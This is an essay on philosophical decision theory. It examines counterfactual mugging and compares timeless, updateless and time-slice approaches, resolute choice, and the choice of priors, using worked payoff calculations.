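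TDT's failure is more surprising, because Yudkowsky designed TDT for problems with predictors. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) extends the causal graphs used in CDT so that an agent can represent itself as a computation whose result may also appear elsewhere, such as in a predictor's model. A TDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky estimated that the theory, properly set up, would solve 95% of the problems of this type he had seen in the literature.

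One problem on his list was Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver who is very good at reading faces finds you dying of thirst in the desert and offers you a lift if you will pay $100 when you reach town. Once you are in town, paying gains you nothing. CDT and EDT agents would therefore refuse to pay, and the driver sees this in their faces and leaves them behind. A TDT agent would pay, so the driver gives it a lift and it survives.

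TDT handles the hitchhiker but not the mugging because of the order in which it does things. The agent uses its observations to settle the facts that don't depend on its decision procedure. It then supposes an output for the procedure and works out what follows. The driver's decision depends on that output, so when the agent supposes "refuse", it finds itself back in the desert. But the coin toss doesn't depend on the output, so the coin stays tails whether the agent supposes "pay" or "refuse". (The updateful FDT that MacDermott and colleagues define holds the whole observation fixed, so it would refuse to pay the driver too.)

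Yudkowsky acknowledged the gap in July 2009, a few months after Nesov's post. He thought that paying was the only reflectively consistent answer, meaning the only one an agent wouldn't want to reprogram itself to change, but he had no general theory that gave this answer. He wanted to decide as if he didn't know how the coin had landed, but could not say formally how a choice made in one state of knowledge should depend on a different one. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he wrote that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of TDT's open problems with updateless decision theory. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) uses counterfactual mugging as its first example and presents a theory with no explicit step for updating.

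One of Yudkowsky's arguments for TDT also works against it. He says that CDT and EDT agents would imitate a TDT agent on a large class of problems if given the option. In the same way, a TDT agent that learned of Omega's game before the toss would choose to become an agent that pays.

### Is the fault in the updating or in the decision rule?

The LessWrong Wiki describes TDT's answer to the mugging as apparently undefined. If the theory starts from updated beliefs, it clearly refuses, but it is less clear whether updating is part of the theory. In the 2010 argument under *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, one participant said that TDT gets this problem wrong because it updates. The reader who considered a bad update a separate error replied that TDT would pay anyway, because an agent with a policy of paying can count the heads payout in its expected utility.

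The reader was wrong that TDT would pay. Counting the heads payout gives a total of $4,950 only if heads keeps its prior probability of 0.5, so the reader was in effect describing an updateless theory.

The reader's view that the bad update isn't TDT's mistake is harder to dismiss. If beliefs come from a separate stage, perhaps TDT just needs a better updating stage, but it is difficult to say what the better beliefs would be. If the agent still gave heads a probability of 0.5 after seeing tails, it would pay Omega, provided it also counted the heads payout. But it would also accept a bookmaker's bet that paid $2 on heads and cost $1 on tails, and it would certainly lose the dollar. To turn down the bookmaker, the agent has to take account of the tails it has seen, and to pay Omega, it has to give weight to heads. No single probability for heads can do both if the agent simply multiplies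 payoffs by it.

Evaluating whole policies under the prior avoids this difficulty. Taking the bookmaker's bet only after seeing tails loses $1 on tails and gains nothing on heads, for an expected value of −$0.50. The agent therefore turns the bet down, but it still pays Omega. So the fault lies in how the two stages are combined, because the posterior correctly describes the coin but is not enough to determine the best act when another branch depends on that act.

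### A card game with the same structure

Soares and Fallenstein point out that problems like this don't require a perfect predictor, which makes the case less remote than Omega's powers make it seem. Suppose Omega is right with probability a, whether the agent is a payer or a refuser. In advance, paying is worth 5,000a − 50 dollars, and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − a) dollars because Omega sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer. Paying is worth more whenever a is above 0.505, which is barely better than guessing.

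Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give an example without Omega. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars whichever card she has, so she wants Bob to think it is Low. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² if it is High. This is the squared penalty from the accuracy argument for conditioning, so he does best by stating the probability he believes. They play once. Bob is good at reasoning about Alice, but he is in another room and can't see her face.

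Alice draws a Low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing, the best possible result. If she keeps it hidden, and Bob knows that she would hide either card, he says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents. She has updated on the Low card, so she shows it.

But if Alice's policy is to show Low cards, Bob can work that out. Any card she hides must then be High, so he says 1 and she loses a dollar. Her four possible policies compare as follows.

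| Policy | Loss with Low | Loss with High | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide both | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Show only Low | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show only High | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show both | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |

Alice's best policy, chosen before she sees her card, is to hide it whether it is High or Low. Demski and Garrabrant say that this game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging. The Low card corresponds to tails, and hiding it costs Alice 25 cents, just as paying Omega costs $100. In return, she loses 75 cents less with a High card, just as an agent who would pay Omega gains $10,000 on heads. In both problems, the payoff in one branch depends on what the agent would do in the other. Unlike Omega, Bob offers no strange deal and is only trying to be right about the card.

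Bob doesn't need to be infallible either. Suppose he works out Alice's policy with probability r, and otherwise assumes that she shows Low cards and hides High ones. Hiding both cards then costs her 1 − 0.75r dollars on average, which is less than 50 cents if r is above two-thirds.

He does need to know something about Alice in particular. If he knew only how often players in general show Low cards, her own policy would not affect what he believed about a hidden card, so her sum would split again and she should show the Low card. A press officer who deals with the same reporters every week is closer to Alice's original position. If she denies every false rumour and declines to comment on the true ones, the reporters soon learn that "no comment" means the rumour is true. To keep the true ones secret, she has to decline to comment on some false rumours as well, even when a denial would help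 her employer that day.

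## Why should someone who has seen tails care about heads?

Refusing to pay is easy to defend. An agent that has seen tails believes that Omega will never give it anything in return for its $100.

An agent that refuses to pay after seeing tails can agree that paying was the better policy before the toss, with an expected value of $4,950, and that it would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. It denies only that these facts are relevant to what it should do now, so repeating them doesn't answer its objection.

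The dispute looks less serious than it is when the examples involve only small sums of money. Suppose Omega flips a coin. On tails, it asks a doctor to let one patient die. On heads, it saves a hundred patients if the doctor would have agreed to that request on tails. If the coin lands tails and the doctor agrees, one patient dies and nobody is saved.

### Earlier and later selves as separate agents

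Brian Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* defends time-slice rationality, a general view on which the refuser makes no mistake. A time-slice is a person at a single moment. Lenman, in *Reasons without Humans*, identifies the view's two central claims. The first, Synchronicity, is that every requirement of rationality concerns a single time. The second, Impartiality, is that you should now treat your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times the same way as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

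Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, reaches this view by asking what an agent's options are. He imagines a hiker at a swollen creek who could wade across but seriously doubts that she can. It would be bizarre to call her irrational for looking for another crossing. Hedden concludes that an option must be something the agent can do and believes it can do, and that an agent's options must depend only on its present beliefs and desires. He argues that only decisions the agent can make now meet these conditions. A sequence of acts spread over several years is not an option, so an agent can carry out a disastrous sequence without ever making an irrational decision.

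Hedden's example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a 20-year-old Russian nobleman who will inherit $100,000 at 60. He is a fervent leftist, but he knows he will be an equally fervent rightist by then. He can sign a contract now that gives $50,000 of the inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing ones. At each age he prefers to donate, whatever he does at the other. But at both ages he would rather make neither donation than both, because the two would cancel out. If he can't bind his older self, he makes both. Hedden compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people can each choose sensibly and still get a result they both dislike.

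Unlike the nobleman, whose values change, the mugged agent keeps the same values throughout. DiGiovanni applies Hedden's idea to selves like these, who share their values and differ only in their evidence. He treats "you at time 0" and "you at time 1" as two decision-makers, neither of whom has a privileged view of the world. The later self chooses a single act, rather than a sequence or a policy, and should choose the one that is best given what it now knows.

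DiGiovanni agrees that an earlier self who can really bind the later one should do so whenever that avoids a loss, but he denies that forming an intention is enough to bind it. In his view, your earlier intention no more obliges your later self than your support for a social norm obliges other people to follow it. Resolving to go to the gym can influence your later self, but DiGiovanni argues that it does so by making the gym more attractive than going home. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where he can see what is in both boxes, he struggles to imagine working himself up enough to feel worse about taking both than about taking one.

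DiGiovanni also answers a question that Joe Carlsmith asked about Parfit's hitchhiker. While still in the desert, the hitchhiker would gladly rig up a bomb that would blow off his arm in town if he didn't pay the driver. Carlsmith asked why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni asks us to imagine that the hitchhiker's mother, who wants him to survive as much as he does, meets the two of them in town. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. Few people would wonder why she doesn't just burn it. DiGiovanni thinks the hitchhiker in town is in the same position as his mother, because the rescue has already happened and another agent arranged it.

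This leaves room for a kind of FDT that takes one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem but refuses to pay Omega. One of DiGiovanni's readers raised this possibility, which is much like the updateful FDT that MacDermott and colleagues describe.

However, time-slice rationality alone does not show that the agent should refuse. An updateless agent can remember its prior, and the value it assigns to each policy under that prior is part of its present state of mind. If it pays because of that value, its choice depends only on its present state of mind, as Synchronicity requires. Hedden's view frees the agent from any duty to follow an earlier plan, but to conclude that it should refuse, we also need the premise that an agent should weigh outcomes by its present degrees of belief. This premise is standard, and Hedden works within it, but an updateless agent rejects it.

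### Would a good theory need contracts?

The main argument for paying starts from the contract in Nesov's post, which an agent would spend as much as $4,950 on before the toss. If followers of a decision theory can foresee that they will want protection from its advice, the theory seems defective. Under a better theory, they would pay without a contract.

We can call a theory stable if its followers would act the same way whether or not they could bind themselves beforehand. Updateful theories are unstable in this sense, but the refuser can ask why that is a fault. On DiGiovanni's picture, the earlier self buys the contract because someone else will later be in control and will have different reasons, which is also why a landlord asks for a deposit. Wanting the contract doesn't show that the later self is irrational, any more than wanting a deposit shows that the tenant is.

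Another version of the argument is that "What should I do if the coin lands tails?" and "The coin has landed tails, so what should I do?" are the same question and must have the same answer. They do have the same answer in the umbrella example. But before the toss, an agent that answers "pay" is evaluating the whole gamble, including the $5,000 that this answer adds through the heads branch, while after the toss it is evaluating only what remains. The two answers can therefore differ, and the argument needs a further reason why they should agree.

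A defender of paying may say that the agent on tails is choosing a policy, and that paying is the best one. DiGiovanni replies that it is best only under the prior, and that using the prior here assumes that updatelessness is correct. He is right, but his own position has a similar gap. He sees no independent reason to judge success from any perspective other than the agent's own. Judging from the agent's own perspective favours refusing only if the agent is the time-slice that has seen tails. If the agent is a person who exists both before and after the toss, the prior is as much its own perspective as the posterior is.

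### Giving advice and designing agents

We might settle the matter by asking what a decision theory is for. An adviser takes an agent's beliefs, values and options as they stand and recommends the best option. A designer chooses a decision procedure, puts it into a situation and checks how well it does. An adviser who meets the agent after tails will tell it to refuse, while a designer who doesn't know how the coin will land will build an agent that pays. Perhaps they don't disagree, because they have answered different questions.

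One reason to resist this truce is that an adviser can easily discuss a situation that the agent could never be in. In the smoking lesion problem, for example, CDT recommends smoking. An agent that knows it follows CDT, and knows that CDT agents smoke, can't treat its own smoking as a sign of the lesion, because the statistics about smokers in general don't apply to it. If we describe the problem only by listing the agent's beliefs and options, we may not notice that those beliefs don't fit the agent.

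A designer can avoid this by treating a decision problem as a program that calls the agent's procedure, perhaps more than once, and computes a payoff. For counterfactual mugging, the program would run as follows.

1. Toss a fair coin.
2. If it lands tails, give the procedure the input "The coin landed tails, and Omega wants $100." Take $100 if the answer is "pay".
3. If it lands heads, give the procedure the same input, as a way of predicting it. Hand over $10,000 if the answer is "pay".

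A procedure that answers "pay" averages $4,950 over many runs, and one that answers "refuse" averages $0.

But taking the average already assumes that both results of the toss matter. This is reasonable for a designer, who doesn't know how the coin will land. The agent has already seen tails, though, and was asking why it should care about the average.

The program also gives the procedure a false input in step 3, when the coin has landed heads. Suppose we require the agent's beliefs to be accurate on average across all the calls, including those Omega makes to predict it. The input then has to be "It looks as if the coin landed tails", and the agent should give a probability of 0.5 to existing only in Omega's prediction. If it cares about the money its real counterpart would receive, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 by its *updated* beliefs, so an ordinary updateful agent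 would pay. But this changes the problem, since Nesov's agent is certain that the coin landed tails. Omega might also make its prediction without running anything that has beliefs.

The design view also suggests a different kind of argument, about what makes a set of decisions the work of one agent. An animal's heart, skin and teeth serve a shared purpose, and we might expect an agent's decisions to do the same. Advice that sets them against one another would then be bad. One test for such conflict is whether some other policy would be better from the agent's point of view at every decision it faces. Refusing to pay Omega passes this test, because an agent that has seen tails would, by its updated beliefs, be $100 worse off if it switched to paying. An agent that only wants to do well in the actual world, whichever world that is, can therefore refuse without any conflict of purpose.

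### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Refusing fails the same test in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, a symmetrical version of the game. Omega tosses a fair coin, tells the agent the result, and asks for $100 *whichever* way the coin landed. It then gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. The agent has four possible policies.

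| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Value under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose the agent sees heads and treats its answer on tails as fixed. Whatever that answer is, refusing saves it $100. The same reasoning applies if it sees tails, so it refuses in both cases and gets nothing. An agent that pays in both cases gets $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, so the refuser can't defend itself by saying that it did well in the actual world.

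This is a good argument against ignoring ruled-out branches completely, because if the coin has landed heads, the agent's real winnings depend on what it would have done on tails. But it doesn't show that the agent should care about the money it *would have had* on tails. Let x be 1 if the agent pays in the actual branch and 0 if it doesn't, and let y be 1 if it would have paid in the other branch and 0 if it wouldn't. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, its actual payoff is 10,000y − 100x dollars. In counterfactual mugging, its payoff after tails is −100x dollars, which doesn't depend on what it would have done or won on heads. So an agent can pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma and refuse in counterfactual mugging without contradicting itself.

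Updateful EDT and FDT agents can pay in the dilemma without evaluating policies. They may reason that whatever leads them to pay on heads would also lead them to pay on tails. They then compare $9,900 with $0 and pay, for the same reason that they cooperate with an identical twin. They don't need to give weight to payoffs in a world they have ruled out.

We can weaken this link between the two answers by making Omega ask for $200 on tails and $100 on heads. The difference in price could affect the decision, so the agent can't simply assume that it would give the same answer in both situations. An agent that would pay in either case gets $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails, still far better than nothing.

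Comparing whole policies won't help this agent if it uses its posterior to compare them. After seeing tails, it prefers the policy of paying only on heads, which would give it $10,000, and after seeing heads, it prefers the policy of paying only on tails. So it refuses to pay in both cases and gets $0 again. To do better, it needs to consider both branches when it evaluates policies.

That evaluation can be quite rough. In the original version of the dilemma, paying on both is the best policy for any weight on heads between about 1% and 99%. In counterfactual mugging, paying is better if heads gets a weight of more than about 1%. Someone who compromises by giving ruled-out branches much less weight than the prior does would usually still pay at these stakes. Someone who refuses has to give heads a weight of almost exactly zero. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma challenges that position,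 but an agent on tails can reply that it gains from the dilemma's arrangement, which covers both branches, while it only loses in the mugging.

### Paying without giving up updating

Perhaps refusing is the best act on tails, but the agent should pay anyway because it has committed itself to paying. A simple case of blackmail shows how commitment can help. Omega can threaten to publish something embarrassing unless the agent pays $100. Making the threat leaves Omega slightly worse off unless the agent pays, so Omega makes it only if it predicts that the agent will pay. An agent that has firmly committed itself to refusing never receives the threat.

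Making a separate commitment for every such case would be tedious, so an agent could instead make one general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. If it does this early in life, it will pay Omega on tails, and it can describe paying as cooperating with its past self. It needn't claim that paying is the best act by its present beliefs, or that the heads world is real in any sense. But if it agrees with an FDT agent about what follows from each policy, it will act much as that agent would.

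DiGiovanni agrees that convincing yourself of updatelessness might be reasonable in advance. But he suspects that people overestimate what their intentions can do, and that many who think they have committed themselves could still decide otherwise. This matters a great deal when the predictor is perfect, because if the agent would back out on tails, Omega knows it, and the agent would get nothing on heads. Supporters can reply that people do sometimes get up early because they decided to the night before, but whether anyone could keep a commitment with much higher stakes is a question about psychology.

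The proposal also differs from updatelessness when the agent has never made the general commitment, a case that Nesov's conditions allow. That agent has no reason to make it after seeing tails, when the first result would be a loss of $100, whereas an updateless agent would pay with or without the commitment. If the agent made the commitment years ago, it applies, but the agent still has to work out which commitments would have been good ones by comparing policies under some prior. An updateless agent does the same calculation and differs only in its reason for acting on the result.

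Resolute choice, which Edward McClennen developed in a 1990 book on choice over time, is an older idea of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its defenders typically use it to protect agents whose preferences depart from expected utility, since such agents may otherwise abandon their plans. After seeing tails, a resolute agent that had planned to pay Omega would turn down any bet on heads but still hand over the $100.

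But McClennen's justification for sticking to a plan doesn't fit the mugging well. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains that he wants a plan the agent can defend both when it makes the plan and when it carries it out. Planning saves resources that the agent values at both times. Parfit's hitchhiker can give this defence, because even in town he is glad to be the kind of person the driver rescued. An agent that pays in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma and leaves with $9,900 can give it too. But on tails in counterfactual mugging, a payer is $100 poorer than a refuser and has gained nothing that it values now.

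The agent might care about keeping to its plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests counting this concern as part of the outcome. If breaking the plan is as bad for the agent as losing $150, an ordinary updateful agent will pay Omega $100. But it will refuse if Omega asks for $200, even though a policy of paying $200 would have been worth $4,900 before the toss. So caring about plans leads the agent to the right choice only if it cares enough.

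The general commitment and resolute choice change only the link between the agent's plan and its act, not its beliefs. An agent can therefore use either one and still settle its beliefs before choosing, as long as its choice rule can take account of a plan.

### Does Bayes' rule also defer to a past self?

The refuser may still wonder why an earlier self should have authority over them. One reply is that conditioning also gives an earlier self authority, because Bayes' rule requires an agent's new probabilities to follow from its old ones, and priors are partly subjective. Someone who sees no reason to carry out an earlier plan should therefore explain why they ought to update from their earlier probabilities.

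Supporters of this reply suggest asking what the earlier self would make its later selves do if it could. In an ordinary decision, it would have them condition on what they learn and choose accordingly, but in counterfactual mugging it would have them pay. There are exceptions, since an earlier self may have reason to trust a later one's judgement over its own, for example if the later self has had time to carry out a long calculation.

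A time-slice theorist can accept the comparison and reject both kinds of authority. Hedden does this in *Time-slice rationality* (2015), where he replaces conditioning with a rule that an agent's degrees of belief should be those its *current* evidence supports. An agent that remembers seeing the coin land tails will be sure of tails under either rule, so the refuser doesn't need to defer to its past self about anything.

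Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that this abandons too much. Suppose you build a perfect copy of yourself and your surroundings. On Monday, before the copy exists, you are sure that you once went to school. On Friday the copy wakes up, with experiences and apparent memories identical to yours. On some common assumptions about evidence, your evidence now equally supports your being the original and your being the copy. If your beliefs should depend only on your current evidence, you should then be unsure which you are, and so unsure whether you ever went to school. Schwarz thinks you should stay confident that you are the original, because you knew on Monday exactly what would happen and have learned nothing since then that counts against your earlier belief.

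He points out that if you do become unsure, you can lose money in a predictable way. On Monday you pay $0.90 for a ticket worth $1 if you once went to school. On Saturday you are only about 50% sure that you did, so you sell the ticket back for $0.60 and are $0.30 worse off. You could also deceive yourself on purpose. Someone with a lump that might be cancer could arrange for 100 copies of themselves to exist, all with harmless lumps, and then become confident that their own lump was harmless.

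Schwarz also answers the objection that we have no reason to give a past self's beliefs special weight. He says that conditioning describes how a state of mind should change as information comes in, so the old beliefs matter because the change starts from them. It doesn't tell you to look back later, find your old beliefs and adopt a revised version of them. If you watch someone put two apples into an empty box and take one out, you should think that one is left. Schwarz argues that we can't explain this without saying how your later state should relate to your earlier one. In *Dynamic rationality* he adds that if rational belief depended only on present sensory input, you would have to give up most of your beliefs about the room whenever you closed your eyes.

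Podgorski (2016) raises the related objection that even if Synchronicity were true, it wouldn't be enough to rule out norms that apply over time. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden concedes that there may be requirements on processes such as reasoning, but only ones that derive from more basic requirements on single moments.

If Schwarz is right, the refuser can't dismiss its earlier self merely for being earlier. But his norms for belief don't require it to pay, because an agent that conditions on tails keeps all its old information and adds one new fact. His argument about money doesn't require it to pay either. That argument assumes that an ideally rational agent who cares only about money wouldn't knowingly accept a set of transactions that was certain to lose money, if it could avoid doing so. An agent that refuses Omega loses nothing, whichever way the coin lands.

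Deferring to a past self is also ambiguous in the mugging. Before the toss, the agent judged that if the coin landed tails, paying would cost it $100 and bring it nothing. It also judged that paying was the best policy. Deferring could therefore mean refusing, based on the first judgement, or paying, based on the second. The umbrella walker doesn't face this choice, because both kinds of judgement always lead her to the same act.

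Whether a norm for belief supports paying therefore depends on why we accept it. Schwarz appeals to accuracy and to keeping beliefs that nothing has called into question. These are reasons for holding particular beliefs, and they have no obvious bearing on which policy to follow. But if someone conditions because doing so carries out the plan that looked best in advance, that reason also applies to paying Omega. The economists' version of dynamic consistency is a middle case, since an agent can accept it as a reason to condition and still refuse to pay.

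## How does an explicit updateless rule work, and what does it cost?

An updateless agent can pay Omega without having signed a contract or made a resolution. Its rule for choosing has four steps:

1. Fix a prior over the ways the world could be, and keep it.
2. List the available policies.
3. Work out the expected utility of each policy under the prior.
4. Find the present observation in the best policy, and carry out the act listed there.

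In counterfactual mugging, the best policy is to pay on tails. The agent sees tails, finds "pay" next to "tails" and hands over $100.

### The world as a program

In Wei Dai's original version, from *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent is a program, S. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The world is also a program, which calls S at certain points, and the agent may be unsure which program the world is. For each possible output, the agent considers how the programs it cares about would run if S returned that output on X. It assigns probabilities to those runs using a "mathematical intuition", which Dai leaves unspecified, and picks the output with the highest expected utility.

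The choice of S's output has consequences for Omega's prediction even if Omega runs a different program that always gives the same answers as S.

The agent never conditions on X. If a candidate world never calls S with input X, and nothing in it depends on the answer, that world runs the same way whatever the agent returns. It adds the same amount to every total, so the agent can leave it out. In an ordinary decision, this has the same effect as ruling the world out by conditioning. But in counterfactual mugging, the heads world depends on the agent's answer to "tails" through Omega's prediction, so the agent has to keep it in.

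An updateless agent still uses evidence, despite the name. The best policy for the umbrella walker is to follow the forecast, so an updateless walker who hears "rain" carries her umbrella. She uses the forecast to determine which part of her policy applies.

Dai gives an example in which an updateless agent states the textbook probabilities. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one at a time without replacement, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball is red. Its score for each draw is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. The agent looks for the policy with the highest average score over all possible orders of the balls.

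Let q be the number this policy assigns to the history "one ball drawn, and it was red". Of the orders that begin with a red ball, 4/9 have a red ball next, so q should maximise

(4/9) × log q + (5/9) × log(1 − q),

which gives q = 4/9. A conditioning agent would say 4/9 too. For the conditioning agent, though, 4/9 is a belief that it goes on to use in choosing, while the updateless agent gets 4/9 as the result of choosing.

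### From UDT 1.0 to UDT 1.1

Dai's 2009 agent chooses an output for the input it actually has, a rule now called UDT 1.0. In 2010 Dai changed the rule so that the agent chooses a whole policy, which became UDT 1.1. McAllister (2011) writes out both rules in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*. Let E be a possible run of all the programs, U(E) its utility, and M the probability that the agent's mathematical intuition gives to that run.

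- UDT 1.0: on input X, return the output Y that maximises Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E).
- UDT 1.1: find the policy f that maximises Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E), then on input X return f(X).

The second sum doesn't contain X, so the agent can do the whole calculation before observing anything. The four steps above describe UDT 1.1.

The two versions give the same result in counterfactual mugging, where the agent has to choose after only one input. They can differ when it has to choose after any of several inputs. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, someone flips a coin, shows the agent the result and lets it choose between $10 and $20. The agent gets nothing if its choice differs from the one it would have made had the coin landed the other way.

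Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent sees tails and assigns probability h to the claim that it would have said "$10" on heads. If it treats the two answers as independent, saying "$10" has an expected value of 10h dollars and saying "$20" has an expected value of 20(1 − h), so it says "$10" whenever h is above two-thirds. If it is equally confident after heads that it would have said "$10" on tails, it says "$10" there too. Its expectations are then correct, but it earns $10 when it could have earned $20. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the four policies, which are worth $20, $10, $0 and $0, and says "$20" on both heads and tails.

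The UDT 1.0 agent might avoid this problem by reasoning that whatever makes it say "$20" on tails would also make it say "$20" on heads. But that reasoning fails if we change the game so that the agent must say "A" or "B" and wins only if its two answers *differ*. If it assumes that its answers match, it expects to lose whatever it says. A UDT 1.1 agent finds the two winning policies, "A" on heads and "B" on tails or the reverse, and follows one of them using a fixed tie-breaking rule.

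### Probability as care

After seeing tails, the updateless agent still gives heads a weight of 0.5. This weight can't be its confidence that the coin landed heads, because the agent would turn down any bet on heads that a bookmaker offered it now. So it isn't obvious what the weight measures.

Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, considers four readings of the probability of a possible world:

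- Only one world is real, and the probability is a belief about which one.
- All possible worlds are real, and the probability is a belief about which one I am in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and the probability measures how real each one is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the probability measures how much I care about each one.

He thinks all four have the same trouble, which is that the starting numbers look arbitrary. He leans towards the last because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

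On the last reading, an agent that pays Omega cares equally about the heads world and the tails world. When it sees tails, it learns which world it is in but doesn't care any less about the other, just as a parent doesn't stop caring about a child who has left the room. An agent that refuses cares only about the world it is in. This reading describes their disagreement well, but I doubt it would persuade either agent to change sides, since neither has made a mistake by its own values.

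On this reading, it is also unclear whether anyone's probabilities can be wrong. *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* describes a coin that lands heads 90% of the time as one for which the author cares nine times as much about the futures with heads. Someone with other numbers would then seem to have different values, rather than a false belief. A reader of Dai's post asked why he shouldn't care only about the worlds in which everything works out to his liking. The reply was that he doesn't have such values. If he learned that every possible world was real, he presumably wouldn't put all his money into lottery tickets, so he must already care more about ordinary worlds. People can also be wrong about what follows from their own weights, as when someone gives equal weight to every order of the ten balls but says 0.9 after the first red one.

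Choices alone can't fully separate probability from value. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi (2026) notes that a person might prefer a bet that pays $1 if there is no hyperinflation to one that pays $10 if there is, even if they think hyperinflation quite likely, because the $10 would buy very little. To avoid this problem, he imagines bets whose payoff is a happy planet appearing somewhere far away. But he thinks these bets also fail for some questions, such as whether we live in a simulation, because it matters whether the planet would appear inside or outside the simulation.

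UDT still needs ordinary beliefs for its mathematical intuition, because whether Omega's program gives the same answer as S is a question of fact, and caring more about one answer doesn't make it true. An updateless agent can also calculate a posterior if asked, but doesn't use it to choose. UDT joins belief and choice by dropping the separate posterior from the decision and treating the weights on worlds as part of the agent's preferences. Dai also lets an agent care about combinations of worlds, for example by wanting its fortunes on heads and tails to be roughly equal. Such preferences may not divide into a probability for each world and a utility for what happens there.

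### Updateless agents that disagree

Choosing a policy from the prior doesn't determine how to value a gamble. Suppose that paying on tails earns $Z on heads, instead of $10,000. For an agent that maximises expected money, paying is worth

0.5 × Z − 0.5 × 100,

so it pays if Z is above 100.

Lara Buchak's alternative to expected utility starts with the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of getting the improvement and r describes the agent's attitude to risk. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p², which makes a 50% chance count as 25%. Paying is then worth

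−100 + 0.25 × (Z + 100) = 0.25Z − 75,

so this agent pays only if Z is above 300.

If Z is 250, the first agent values paying at $75 and pays, while the second values it at −$12.50 and refuses. Both are updateless and have the same beliefs about the coin and Omega. A third agent, with $1,000 and logarithmic utility in wealth, pays if Z is above about 111. All three would pay in the standard version of the case. Dai took no firm position on this and called maximising expected utility under mathematical uncertainty "a temporary placeholder".

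The agent also still needs a way to suppose that it performs an act. Imagine that Omega scans the agent on Monday, tosses the coin on Tuesday and reveals the result on Wednesday. On Tuesday evening, someone offers the agent a chance to commit to paying. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, an EDT agent accepts, because its commitment is evidence of what the scan showed. A CDT agent refuses, because the scan is in the past. It would have accepted before Monday's scan, so committing before seeing the coin may be too late for a CDT agent.

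### Which prior?

The puzzle specifies that the coin is fair and Omega is honest, but an agent outside a puzzle needs another source for its prior. It could use its beliefs from this morning, its beliefs from when it first existed, or a state of complete ignorance.

Dai doubts that any set of probabilities can represent complete ignorance. A common proposal, the Solomonoff prior, gives more weight to worlds that a shorter computer program can generate. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so choosing a language already puts information into the prior. Matolcsi imagines a friend who thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. In some contrived programming language, a very short program can generate a world with the laws of physics and Bigfoot in the next room, so the friend can defend his 50%. Supporters of the prior reply that the choice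 of language matters less and less as evidence accumulates. Matolcsi answers that nobody has unlimited evidence, and that he has to decide now whether to open the door.

An updateless agent can use the supporters' reply in ordinary decisions, where its best policy matches conditioning. The reply is weaker when branches are linked. Suppose the agent's prior gives a 1% chance to living on a planet of lizards instead of on Earth. The lizards admire updateful reasoning, and they reward anyone who would have refused Omega on Earth. Refusing is then the better policy if the reward is worth more than

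0.99 × $4,950 / 0.01 = $490,050.

An updateless agent can see that it is on Earth and still refuse Omega because of the lizards. An updateful agent also refuses Omega, but it stops taking the lizards into account once it sees where it is.

One reply is that ordinary Bayesians have similar trouble. Someone who gives enough weight to a god that punishes apple-eaters after death will never eat an apple. A sensible prior would give very little weight to such gods and lizards, and for every planet that rewards refusers there might be another that rewards payers. But the apple-avoider might still face that punishment, whereas the updateless agent knows that it isn't on the lizards' planet. It would also be surprising if all the imaginary rewards cancelled exactly.

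### Acting on an early mistake

Even a reasonable-looking prior may contain errors. An updateful agent gradually stops relying on a bad prior as evidence comes in, but an updateless agent may keep acting on it. *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which Alice warns Bob that she will beat him up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen, carrying out the threat only adds to her losses. UDT may still require it if Bob seldom steals from people who carry out such threats.

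Suppose a theft costs Alice $50 and retaliating costs her another $200. She thinks Bob is probably the sort of person she can deter, who would steal with probability 0.02 if she would retaliate and 0.9 if she wouldn't. But she gives a 5% chance to his being reckless, in which case he steals with probability 0.9 whatever she would do. The policy of retaliating costs her

0.95 × 0.02 × $250 + 0.05 × 0.9 × $250 = $16

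on average, and letting him off costs her $45. So she adopts the policy of retaliating.

Then Bob steals from her. If Alice conditioned on the theft, she would be about 70% confident that he is reckless and that her threat was never going to work. If she is updateless, she retaliates anyway. That is the right policy if 5% was a sensible starting probability that he is reckless. If she should have started at 90%, the policy of retaliating costs her $203 on average, and she is following it because of her mistaken starting point.

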